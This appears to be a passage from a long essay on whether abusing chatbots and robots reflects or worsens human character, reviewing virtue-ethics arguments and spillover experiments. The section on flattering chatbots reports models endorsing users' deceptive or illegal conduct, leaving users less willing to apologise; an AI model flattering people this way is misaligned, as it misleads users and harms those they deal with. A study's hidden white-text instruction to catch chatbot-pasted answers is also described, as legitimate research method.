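Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, agree with Sparrow that abusing a robot reveals a defect of character, and add that it reinforces the defect and sets a bad example. They call social robots moral patients, but mean only that people's conduct toward robots matters morally, not that robots can be wronged.

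Cappuccio and colleagues argue that robots matter here and cars do not because of recognition, the process by which people come to see themselves through how others treat them. A car obeys its driver, but a social robot also appears to acknowledge its owner as a person and as its master. Anyone can become such a master without the wisdom or accountability expected of people in authority, and the robot never judges how its owner uses it. Cappuccio and colleagues think the owner will probably come to feel entitled, having got used to being served and never challenged. They fear that this could be worse than owning human slaves in one respect, since a slave at least calls the master's conduct into question.

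This account fits a perfectly obedient machine better than it fits some current chatbots, because Guey and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended the conversation under sustained abuse. The account also brings back the causal claim that servile machines make people domineering, and Cappuccio and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is sparse. Someone who doubts that claim can still accept that enjoying such power reflects badly on a person.

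In his wider work on robots, Coeckelbergh attributes part of the fault to the individual's surroundings. He takes from Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that people learn virtues within a practice, a shared activity with its own history and standards of excellence. From the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu he takes the idea that people absorb habits of posture, tone and gesture from their social surroundings without anyone intending it. He therefore describes abuse as a performance that the people around the abuser have helped to choreograph. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home, at school or at a football club. The child is still responsible, but blaming only the child leaves the practice unchanged. In an office, this approach would mean asking who taught the man to talk that way and who laughed when he did.

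### What carries the judgement

An actor who plays a torturer eight times a week says crueller things than most chatbot users type, and he says them to a real person who screams realistically in response. People don't infer from this that he is cruel, so realism and repetition are not enough to make an act vicious.

A novelist goes further in one way, because she has to imagine what the torturer enjoys. Sparrow has some sympathy for the view that fiction and fantasy lie inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral judgement does not apply, since art would be fraught if every thought it evoked counted as a real commitment. He doesn't accept this view entirely, because people condemn racist representations. He also thinks someone who enjoys poring over true-crime accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. So the novelist is not vicious if she wants to understand cruelty or make readers feel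 its horror, but she may be if she writes the scenes because the pain excites her.

A person playing a violent game chooses his victims, which makes him more like the chatbot user. Most players probably enjoy winning, or the absurdity of a body flying across the screen. A player who ignores the game's goals to make one character beg for as long as possible is harder to defend.

The comparison that matters most at work is between a tester who dislikes her job and a user who torments a chatbot for fun. Suppose they send the same fifty messages and receive the same replies. The tester wants to know when the model fails and would gladly let software do the typing, while the user wants the pleading. Realism and repetition are identical, so only motive and pleasure can separate them. Cappuccio and colleagues draw a similar line between a man who collects sex robots in order to brutalise them and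 a patient who does the same things in supervised therapy to overcome violent tendencies. They also excuse a worker who kicks walking robots all day to test their balance, because he has no social relationship with them and the job requires him not to form one. (They warn elsewhere that suppressing empathy has a psychological cost, so he may be blameless and still pay for it.)

A tester may also have an excellent reason for her work and still gradually come to relish the model's begging. On Sparrow's account that relish is a fault, even though the test is as useful as before. Another tester may be delighted when the model breaks, as a chess player is by checkmate. This isn't cruel, because her pleasure is in succeeding and not in the begging. A rough check is to ask how the person would feel if the model answered every insult flatly. The second tester would record the result and try something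 else, while a person who enjoys the suffering would be disappointed.

Vice does not require pleasure, however. The man with two butlers may not enjoy swearing at the black one, but his contempt is bad enough. Jordan's essay describes a woman who loses her job to a robot and attacks it in a rage. He finds irascibility, spite and perhaps envy in the attack, but does not mention cruelty. Hostility to a machine can also have a respectable source. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, Sparrow discusses a young woman in Brisbane who kicked a robot dog in the head. He suggests that some hostility toward such machines may be a sign of a healthy democracy when police and armies use them.

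Repetition and realism still matter as evidence of vice. Sparrow (2017) points out that character shows only over time, in what a person tends to do. Aristotle distinguished vice from incontinence, in which a person knows better but gives way to an impulse. Someone who swears at a chatbot after its third wrong answer and then feels silly is incontinent at worst, but a passing impulse doesn't explain why someone would return every evening to abuse it. Realism matters because a person who insults a program that returns only error codes can hardly be enjoying its distress.

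### Cruelty without a victim

Cruelty seems to require a victim, or at least a belief that there is one. The employee in the opening example knows the chatbot feels nothing, so he can't be trying to hurt it. Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder does not answer this objection, because an incompetent murderer believes his victim is real. Someone who stabs a pillow, knowing it is a pillow, has not attempted murder.

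Sparrow does better when he appeals to thoughts and desires. A man who daydreams every night about a colleague's humiliation is spiteful even though he knows it isn't happening. Similarly, the employee may enjoy the idea of suffering without believing that the suffering is real. This reply works, but it narrows the argument to people who enjoy the apparent suffering, leaving out those who find it funny that a computer program grovels. The two can be hard to distinguish in a transcript. Some philosophers reject even the narrower claim. Sparrow cites Stephen Kershnar, who argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on anyone's character.

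### Whether people have stable characters

Gilbert Harman and John Doris raised a more general difficulty, known as situationism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains, they argued that most people lack "global" traits, which appear consistently across many situations. In one experiment they relied on, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, but only 7% helped when a stranger beside them did nothing. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were lethal electric shocks. If such features of a situation decide how people behave, it is a mistake to ask what sort of person would do something. According to *A Response to Harman*, Harman thought that people who explain behaviour by character traits usually overlook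 the situation.

Defenders of virtue ethics have several replies. *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the data but argues that the experimental situations were inadequate tests of anyone's character. Cappuccio and colleagues object that experiments that record only outward behaviour miss the inner struggle of someone who acts against her better judgement. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how people behave outside the laboratory. The encyclopedia cites an analysis of 219 street-camera recordings of aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases.

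Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, criticises both sides. The most troubling findings are that trivial influences, such as smells or subliminal cues, change how people behave. These findings have replicated poorly, yet most defenders of virtue made their theories impossible to test instead of pointing this out. He reports that situations explain 24 to 74% of the variation in behaviour, while personality traits explain 3 to 18%. But the situational factors behind those figures, such as having a job to do or facing blame, give people reasons to act, so the figures do not show that circumstances simply control people.

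Perhaps the most popular reply is that virtue was always rare, as Aristotle thought. This preserves virtue ethics as an ideal, but it does not help anyone diagnose vice from chat logs. Harman and Doris also doubted that global vices are common. If they are right, a man who torments a chatbot probably has a "local" trait, which they accept, such as being cruel to chatbots when he is bored in the evenings. That may still be ugly, but it gives his manager little reason to expect that he will bully the trainees. A manager who does expect it is again making a prediction about behaviour, which needs its own evidence.

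### Moralism

Another objection is that what adults do alone with a machine is nobody else's business if it harms no one. Moralizing about private conduct has a bad record, particularly on sex. Cappuccio and colleagues largely agree in practice. They do not want to censor what adults do privately with robots, even when it may corrupt those adults, because they think people become better more through good examples and their own efforts than through prohibitions. They prefer guidance for designers and codes of conduct for employers and public officers.

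By itself, the argument from character supports thinking badly of someone but not punishing him. An employer has somewhat stronger grounds for punishment than a neighbour, since the employee is using the firm's time and systems and colleagues may see the results. Even so, the employer can forbid tormenting the office chatbot for fun without investigating what its users secretly enjoy.

### What this argument condemns

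The clearest case of a vicious act is sustained torment for its own sake, by someone who enjoys the apparent suffering. Building a tool for this purpose may be worse than using one. Sparrow argues in his 2017 paper that designing a robot for abuse expresses bad attitudes more strongly than abusing it, because the design takes long, deliberate work, often by a team. Degrading jokes are vicious when they express contempt for real people. If Sparrow is right that the community determines what an act represents, someone who adapts a racial slur to use on a chatbot can't make it harmless by saying he meant only the software.

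The argument barely applies to an outburst after a wrong answer, which shows a short temper at most. It does not apply to an engineer who puts a threat into a prompt because he thinks it improves the answers, or to a tester who plays an abuser to find failures. By the same reasoning, researchers who induce distress-like output are not at fault while they are trying to learn something, but they are if they keep adding trials because the replies amuse them. Software that sends ten thousand insults overnight enjoys nothing, so any fault would have to lie with the person who set it running, and would depend on why he did.

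## Experiments on how dealing with machines affects treatment of people

To test for spillover, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to mistreat a machine and others to treat it neutrally, then measure how both groups treat a person. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the abusers were already harsher. Only one experiment seems to come close to this design. Participants blamed ChatGPT for poor work and then wrote an email to a subordinate, but the results are hard to interpret.

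Most of the other experiments concern the first or third link in the causal chain. Those on the first link measure how reluctant people are to hurt a machine. Those on the third test whether people treat one another worse after dealing with a machine, but participants have usually done nothing worse to the machine than make a curt request. The second link has hardly been studied. Nobody seems to have asked people to abuse a machine for weeks and checked whether it became easier.

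### Reluctance to hurt a robot

In 2005, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. An experimenter told participants to give the robot increasingly strong electric shocks, and all of them continued to the strongest. In Milgram's experiment, 40% of participants did so when the human victim was in the same room. People may be somewhat reluctant to hurt a robot, but an experimenter can apparently overcome that reluctance fairly easily.

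Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal measured reluctance more directly in 2015. They asked people to hit a small, bug-like toy robot with a mallet and recorded how long each person hesitated. People with more empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer, and this relationship was stronger when the experimenters had introduced the robot with a story. Hitting a toy therefore seems to engage ordinary sympathy, at least in people who have a lot of it. But the experiment examined how a person's character affects the way they treat a robot, so it doesn't show whether mistreating robots changes a person's character.

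Children sometimes abuse robots without being told to. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues put a robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 13 days and interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused it. Most of them saw the robot as humanlike and said they had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Dražen Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when children turn abusive and programmed the robot to leave beforehand, which reduced the abuse. A child who enjoys hitting something he thinks can notice is close to the case that worried Kant, but neither team set out to study how these children treated their brothers and sisters afterwards.

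The videos of robot abuse mentioned in the last section come from a single study of 201 people, reported in both *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason*. Each person watched one 35-second video. Average anger was 3.0 for a spider-like robot, 4.2 for a two-legged one and 4.1 for a humanoid, and the type of robot accounted for about 8% of the variation in anger. However, software that read the viewers' expressions through their webcams detected anger mainly in people who watched the two-legged robot, while those who watched the humanoid looked hardly angrier than those who watched the spider. The acts also differed between videos. Someone pulled off the spider's legs one by one, whereas people laughed as they kicked and shoved the other two robots, so some of the anger may have been about the laughing.

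These studies measured what people did to a robot or felt about one, but not how the participants then treated other people, so none of them tests spillover. Like the cases that Flattery collects, they are evidence only about the first link.

### People who abuse chatbots are often abusive to people as well

Several studies examine whether the same people mistreat both machines and humans. For *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026) surveyed 289 people, mostly young women, about bullying and about their behaviour toward chatbots. Participants answered six questions about how often they did things such as calling a chatbot names, threatening it or making sexually offensive comments to it. Their total scores could range from 6 (never) to 30 (always).

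| Experience of bullying | People | Average score for abusing chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Both bullied others and suffered bullying | 25 | 14.9 |
| Only bullied others | 11 | 11.6 |
| Neither | 224 | 7.0 |
| Only suffered bullying | 29 | 6.7 |

Pál and colleagues conclude from a regression that a history of bullying is not enough by itself to explain abuse of chatbots. Their averages make this doubtful, because even people who had only bullied others scored well above people who had neither bullied nor been bullied, though the first group had just 11 people, too few to settle the question. People who had only been bullied scored lowest, which is evidence against the idea that victims commonly take out their anger on chatbots.

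The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes similar results from Strait and colleagues, who found that people who tweeted abusively about robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. They attributed this to some people having stronger antisocial tendencies than others. If that is right, an employee's abuse of the office chatbot could be a warning sign about him even though it hadn't made him worse.

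Lima and Morisseau think there is little evidence that people who abuse assistants go on to treat other people the same way. They also cite an early study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. Users insulted it far more often and more aggressively than people insult one another, but the insults differed from the curses people direct at a faulty tool. The researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the chatbot as something between an object and a person. Knowing that the words are harmless may keep users from carrying the abuse over to people, but those who treat a chatbot as partly a person may be less likely to keep chatbots and people separate.

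### Harsher judgements after talking to a bot

The best-known spillover experiment comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). Across two studies, 1,261 people each spent two and a half minutes inventing a funny photo caption with a partner. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was always GPT-4. Everyone then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", that supposedly came from another participant called Taylor.

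People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The difference was d = 0.24 in the first study. In the second, it was 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would give the lower rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

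The result is fairly trustworthy. Tey and colleagues preregistered both studies, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data, and the second study replicated the first. They also asked 946 other people to rate the captions, to check whether one group had simply seen better ones while working, and found no difference in quality.

But the participants did not mistreat the AI. They were more demanding with it than with "Alex" and treated it more as a means to an end, but they were no less polite. Nobody assigned them to be demanding, so the experiment can't show that their demands caused the harsher ratings. Talking to a person may also make people more generous. The experiment had no group that worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI made people harsher or "Alex" made them kinder.

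Some research on automated shops and hotels makes the second explanation more plausible. Nanyang Technological University's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which people served by machines were less willing to donate or volunteer than people served by human staff. They felt less connected to others, which explained the difference better than fear of AI did. When the researchers first reminded participants of their existing relationships, the difference largely disappeared. Nobody in these experiments was rude to a machine. If missing human contact is the cause, employees who are polite to a chatbot would be affected as much as those who swear at it.

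### Less cooperation after playing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,171 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Participants first played ten rounds with a simple program, which some believed was a bot and others believed was a human. They then played ten rounds with a real person.

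People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards, with an odds ratio of 0.48 in the first study and 0.74 in the second. If 60% of people would otherwise cooperate, these ratios would lower that to about 42% and 53%, respectively. The standard conversion gives a d of roughly 0.4 and 0.17.

The second figure is more reliable. In the first study, people who had played a bot were also more suspicious that their next partner was not real, which may explain why they cooperated less. Harrell and Traeger had paired people with the same experience in the first game, so two people who had just faced a selfish bot could easily convince each other that they were facing another. In the second study they paired people at random. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the effect on cooperation shrank but remained.

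Part of this experiment bears on whether obliging machines spoil people. Harrell and Traeger gave each program one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or copy the partner's last move (tit for tat). As the rounds went on, participants took advantage of always-cooperative bots more than of supposed humans who did the same. In both studies, though, the effect of having played a bot on later cooperation with a real person was about the same whatever the bot's strategy, and people whose partner had always cooperated were more cooperative afterwards than people whose partner had chosen at random. If Cappuccio and colleagues were right to fear that servants who never object make their masters feel entitled, cooperation should have dropped especially sharply after playing the always-cooperative bot.

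Practice at being selfish doesn't explain the result very well either. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how often each participant had defected in the first game, and people who had played a bot still cooperated less in the second. Lower empathy explained part of the effect. Participants reported less empathy for a bot than for a human partner before either side had made a move, and adjusting for this raised the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. So people who played a bot seem to have started the first game with less empathy and carried some of that into the second, rather than losing compassion as they played.

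The partner's behavior mattered more than whether it was a bot. People who had played against tit for tat were much more cooperative with the real person than people who had faced a random partner (odds ratio 1.93 in the second study). This benefit had faded by about the fifth round. The effect of a partner who always defected took a few rounds to appear but then lasted until the end of the game. These effects were about equally strong for bots and supposed humans. A model that answers an insult with an insult might therefore do more harm than one that stays civil, though a game about money is very different from an argument with a chatbot.

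### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to a subordinate

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether mistreating AI makes people treat each other worse. The researchers recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work and gave them two tasks to do with ChatGPT. The first was to write a public statement for a toy company after one of its products had made children ill. The second was to decide whether the company should warn its customers, which could cause it to collapse. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four tones to use when asking ChatGPT for improvements. One group praised ChatGPT and told it to feel proud, another blamed it and told it to be ashamed, a third expressed anger, and the last stayed neutral.

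Each participant then received an email from a fictional subordinate, Jamie, who admitted to forgetting a critical testing step for a product the company had just released. Participants had five minutes to write the reply they would send in real life, without help from an AI. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious". Nineteen replies contained the word. Two raters who did not know which group each participant was in scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5.

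| Rating of the email to Jamie | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The averages and spreads for negative emotion imply an effect size (d) of about 0.7, three times what Tey and colleagues found. But the emails after blame were fairly mild, at about 2 on a scale where 5 means "very much".

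Bernays and colleagues conclude that people become more hostile to others after blaming ChatGPT. Their results do not establish this, because they report differences only between blame and praise, and none between blame and the neutral tone. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher to Jamie, or praising it may have made them kinder. The second would be a reason to encourage praise, not to worry about insults. The researchers also report no difference between the emails of people who expressed anger at ChatGPT and those of any other group, though most users who abuse a chatbot do so by shouting at it in anger.

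There are other explanations too. ChatGPT improved its answers more after praise than after a neutral request, so the people who praised it may have been in a better mood because their work had gone well. The blame group had also just practised telling someone to feel ashamed of careless work, and then received a message from someone who had been careless. They may have reused the phrasing, especially with only five minutes to write. That would be a kind of spillover, but it may not last until the next morning or appear in a message to a colleague who has done nothing wrong.

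The experiment was also small, with about 38 emails per group, and significant results from small groups tend to exaggerate the true effect. If the real difference between blame and a neutral tone were only as large as the one Tey and colleagues found, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 270 people in each group, about seven times as many as Bernays and colleagues used. The experiment takes less than an hour and needs no special equipment, so it would be cheap to repeat on that scale, with sustained insults instead of mild blame and a second email a week later.

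### Children and voice assistants

Much has been written about parents' fear that Alexa teaches children to bark orders, but there is little evidence on whether it does. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) found that 72% of parents perceived mistreatment when someone was aggressive toward a device, compared with 12% when the behaviour was neutral. Parents also felt more sympathy for the device when the behaviour was aggressive. These results show how parents view aggression toward devices, but not how that aggression affects anyone.

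The most relevant experiment on children tested a habit of speech rather than rudeness. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) had 22 children talk to an animated character or robot that sometimes spoke very slowly. The children learned that they could speed it up by saying "bungo", a made-up word. When their parents later spoke slowly, most of the children said "bungo" to them too, but far fewer said it to a researcher who did the same.

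Children can learn a way of speaking to a machine in one short session and then use it with a person. They also seem to choose whom they use it with, and many probably used it as a joke with a parent. No experiment appears to have tested whether being rude to a voice assistant changes how children treat people. If one found that rudeness carries over too, it would support Regev's point about swearing at the dinner table.

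### Customers who watch someone mistreat a robot

Seeing someone else mistreat a machine could also affect a person. Van der Hoeven, in *When Robots Are Mistreated*, describes a 2025 study by Taeshik Gong of customers who saw another customer mistreat a service robot. Gong found that some imitated the incivility and came to see it as normal, while others felt empathy and behaved more helpfully toward the robot.

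This is relevant to the fourth link, but it concerns how witnesses treat the robot. Gong told Willing (2025), in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*, that the way customers treat robots "may generalize" to human staff, but this is a conjecture, not a finding. Lima and Morisseau suggest why witnesses might matter even if the abuser is unaffected. When a man insults a female-voiced assistant in front of other people, they may think he is talking about women and, if nobody objects, conclude that talking about women this way is acceptable.

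### Machines that seem to have feelings

Some experiments have found that people think less of others after only reading about or watching a machine. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine appears to have emotions, people see it as more like a human. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, their view of humans drops closer to their view of the machine. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanisation.

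*Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports five experiments with about 1,900 people in total, all preregistered according to its *Methodological Details Appendix*. In the first, 195 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind than those who saw it do parkour. They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsules and tracking their movements.

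The next two experiments narrowed down the cause. In the second, with 451 people, the dancing robot increased dehumanisation when its abilities resembled a human's, but reduced it when the researchers described the robot as having superhuman powers such as X-ray vision. Kim and McGill attribute the reduction to a contrast effect, in which the robot seems so different from humans that it reminds people of their own humanity. In the third, 651 people each read about one of three AI services. A therapy program that could respond to subtle emotions increased dehumanisation, but a medical program that was very good at analysing data did not.

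The last two experiments measured behaviour. In one, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally capable or emotionally limited. They then read about poor working conditions at Amazon and chose between a chance to win an Amazon gift card and a chance to win a Costco one. Those who read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon more often. Kim and McGill take this to mean that they cared less about the workers, but praise for AI could also have made a technology company more attractive. The fifth experiment avoids this problem. Its 331 participants read about a company's virtual assistant and could give their 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of the company's human agents. They gave less often when the assistant was described as having social and emotional skills.

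These experiments are relevant to what an organisation should tell its staff, although no participant mistreated a machine and most never interacted with one. If seeing feelings in a machine lowers people's regard for one another, a campaign to make employees gentler by telling them that the chatbot has feelings could backfire, much as Bryson feared. Researchers who spend their days reading distress-like output might also come to have less regard for other people, since that output makes a model look emotionally capable. It is unknown whether the effect lasts beyond a single session or grows with exposure.

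### Flattering chatbots

A 2026 study in *Science* found another way a chatbot could make people behave worse. Myra Cheng and colleagues began by comparing the verdicts of eleven AI models with those of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that the chatbots endorsed a user's actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. In one case, someone had left rubbish in a place without bins, and the humans pointed out that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home.

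The team then ran experiments on how such flattery affects people. Those who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise or make amends, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* adds that they rated its advice higher, trusted the chatbot more and were keen to use it again. They often described it as fair and honest.

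This is evidence that one conversation with a chatbot can change how people intend to treat others. In Education Week (2026), a third-grade teacher in Queens reports a similar change, saying that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to sort out problems with each other. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who was not involved in the study, expects the effect to compound because models tend to flatter users more as a conversation goes on.

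But the participants in this study did not mistreat the chatbot, and the harm came from what it told them. The same mechanism could still operate during abuse. If a man calls a chatbot worthless and it apologises and promises to do better, its reply implies that his outburst was justified. An experiment could test this by having the chatbot apologise to half of the people who insult it and reply neutrally to the rest. If only the apologies made people harsher, developers could solve the problem by changing the replies, and there would be less need for a rule about what users type.

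### The norm leakage hypothesis

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, *Communications Psychology*, 2026) brings many of these results together. Since the 1990s, research on computers has emphasised that people bring social habits, such as politeness, to machines. Gu and colleagues propose that habits formed with machines can also carry over to people, which they call norm leakage. In their account, people learn that a chatbot responds just as well to short commands as to polite requests, so they stop being polite to it and gradually begin to speak to humans the same way.

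The hypothesis predicts that people who talk to chatbots a lot will become less polite and more directive with others, expect less give and take, and judge people more harshly. Gu and colleagues suggest that the effects may be stronger in heavy users, with very compliant systems, and in situations where people evaluate one another or buy things from one another. Close relationships may be protected. They think flattery amplifies the effects, because someone used to a capable assistant that never objects may get frustrated when a colleague does.

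They cite as evidence the experiments by Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, and Kim and McGill. They also cite one by Zhang and colleagues, in which people treated unfairly by an AI became less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer. They acknowledge that nearly all of this evidence concerns short-term effects. The main long-term evidence is a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more reported less contact with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used the chatbot more.

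The existing experiments fit the hypothesis less well than this list suggests. Norm leakage starts with people being less polite to AI, but Tey and colleagues found no significant difference in politeness. The harsher ratings in their experiment also appeared after less than three minutes, which is hardly enough time to form a habit. In the study by Harrell and Traeger, empathy dropped before participants had played any rounds. These look more like effects of a person's current frame of mind, which could disappear after a short break. Tey and colleagues suggest testing a "cool down" period between working with an AI and evaluating a person.

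Norm leakage is also a separate worry from cruelty. It applies to an engineer who types "fix this" two hundred times a day and never insults anything, and it might not apply to a tester who spends an afternoon composing elaborate abuse. A study could separate the two by comparing people who send a chatbot the same number of curt, insulting or courteous messages. If norm leakage occurs, the curt group should become ruder to people even though nobody in it was cruel. If cruelty matters instead, only the insulting group should change.

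Gu and colleagues want developers to build models that don't flatter and that respond to demeaning messages calmly and assertively. Lima and Morisseau doubt this would work, because people who feel controlled by a machine may do more of what it discourages to reassert their freedom. Neither side has tested its prediction with people who actually abuse chatbots.

### The studies by link

| Study | Link tested | Result | What it leaves open |
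|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, robot version of Milgram | First: the act engages cruelty or reluctance | Every participant gave the strongest shock | Whether obeying changed how they treated people |
| Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, striking a toy | First | More empathic people hesitated longer | Whether repetition wears the hesitation down |
| Nomura and colleagues, children in a mall | First | Most of 23 abusive children saw the robot as humanlike | How these children treated other children |
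| *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* | First, in onlookers | More anger when the robot had two legs | What abuse does to the abuser |
| Pál and colleagues | Third, by correlation only | People who both bullied and suffered bullying abused chatbots most | Which came first |
| Tey and colleagues | Third, without mistreatment | Harsher ratings of a stranger, d = 0.21 to 0.24 | Whether the AI lowered ratings or a human partner raised them |
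| Harrell and Traeger | Third, without mistreatment | Less cooperation with a person, odds ratios 0.48 and 0.74 | Whether it lasts beyond ten rounds |
| Bernays and colleagues | Third, with mild mistreatment | Harsher emails after blame than after praise, d of about 0.7 | Whether blame is worse than a neutral tone |
| Hiniker and colleagues, "bungo" | Third, for a habit of speech | Most children used the word with a parent | Whether rudeness carries over in the same way |
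| Gong, witnesses in shops | Fourth | Some witnesses imitated the abuse, others felt empathy | Whether witnesses treat human staff worse |
| Kim and McGill | None: exposure to machines that seem to feel | Lower regard for people, and fewer donations to staff | Whether mistreating such a machine adds anything |
| Cheng and colleagues, flattery | None: advice from a chatbot | Less willingness to apologise | Whether a chatbot's apologies to an abuser do the same |

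## What violent games, venting and work with animals show about habituation

Researchers have hardly tested whether repeatedly abusing chatbots strengthens people's disposition to cruelty, which is the second link in the causal chain. The best available evidence comes from older practices: teenagers playing violent video games, angry people punching cushions to calm down, and slaughterhouse workers killing animals. Researchers have followed some of these people for years and compared others with similar people who did something else.

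### When a finding carries over to AI

Research on one practice is evidence about another only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for habituation. Five features seem most important:

- **Realism:** how real the suffering seems to the person causing it. A chatbot's pleas can read like a person's, but most users know that nobody is hurt.
- **Agency:** whether the person chooses the act and carries it out. Someone who insults a chatbot writes every word himself.
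- **Response:** what the target does. A chatbot answers in sentences and may apologise, plead or object.
- **Repetition:** how often the person does it, and for how many months.
- **Purpose:** whether the person does it for fun, to let off steam or because it is a job.

These comparisons can overstate or understate the effects of mistreating AI, because their targets differ in realism from a chatbot. Killing cattle involves a real animal, so the work may change a person in ways that abusing a chatbot would not. A punching bag shows no suffering, so hitting one doesn't arouse compassion and can't wear it down.

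### Violent games: two readings of nearly the same number

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined the results of 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 children and teenagers for between three months and four years. After adjusting for how aggressive the participants already were, the pooled association between violent gaming and later physical aggression was 0.11. It was 0.08 after also adjusting for everything else the studies had recorded. These figures can be read roughly like correlations, where 0 means no association, 1 means a perfect one and 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

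Two years later, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples of about 21,000 young people, mostly from the same studies, and estimated the effect at 0.06. Allowing for sampling error, the true value could plausibly be 0.05 to 0.10 on the adjusted figures of Prescott and colleagues, and 0.03 to 0.08 on those of Drummond and colleagues. Although these ranges overlap heavily, Prescott's team concluded that violent games make children somewhat more aggressive, and Drummond's team concluded that they have no meaningful long-term effect.

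Part of the dispute is whether such a small effect matters. In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, Jay Hull argues that it does, citing his earlier study, which found an effect of 0.083. Over eight months, 4.8% of children who rarely played violent games were sent to the principal for fighting, compared with 9% of those who played them often. If the two groups were the same size, that difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Christopher Ferguson replies in the same article that an effect of this size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Both descriptions are accurate, but a principal would care about four more children in every hundred getting into fights.

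Drummond and colleagues decided before their analysis that anything below 0.10 would not support the hypothesis. They admit that this cutoff is debatable, since one reviewer argued for 0.04 and another for 0.2. On size alone, I think Hull has the better case.

The more serious question is whether the effect is real. Drummond and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from poor measurement. For example, a teenager who exaggerates both how violent his games are and how often he fights will create an association between the two. They compared studies that had guarded against such problems with studies that had not:

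| Safeguard | Pooled r with it | Pooled r without it |
|---|---|---|
| A standard measure of aggression, scored the same way every time | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| A measure of aggression checked against clinical outcomes | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games are | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In the ten samples with the most safeguards, the association was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Longer studies also found slightly smaller effects, the opposite of what we would expect if each year of play added to the harm.

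The analysis of the ten samples was exploratory, and Ferguson was already a well-known critic of the supposed link. Clinical measures may also miss mild changes, because they are designed to identify children with serious problems. Still, a real effect should become clearer with better measurement, and this one almost disappeared. Another careful study, Przybylski and Weinstein's *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), found no association among 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. The researchers used official ratings of the games and asked carers, not the teenagers, about aggression.

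### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

All of these studies observed children who had chosen their own games. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) instead randomly assigned 90 adults, who had played few or no video games in the previous six months, to three groups. For eight weeks, one group played *Grand Theft Auto V* at home, another played *The Sims 3*, a peaceful game about running a household, and the third played nothing. The *Grand Theft Auto* group played for an average of 35 hours, or nearly 40 minutes a day.

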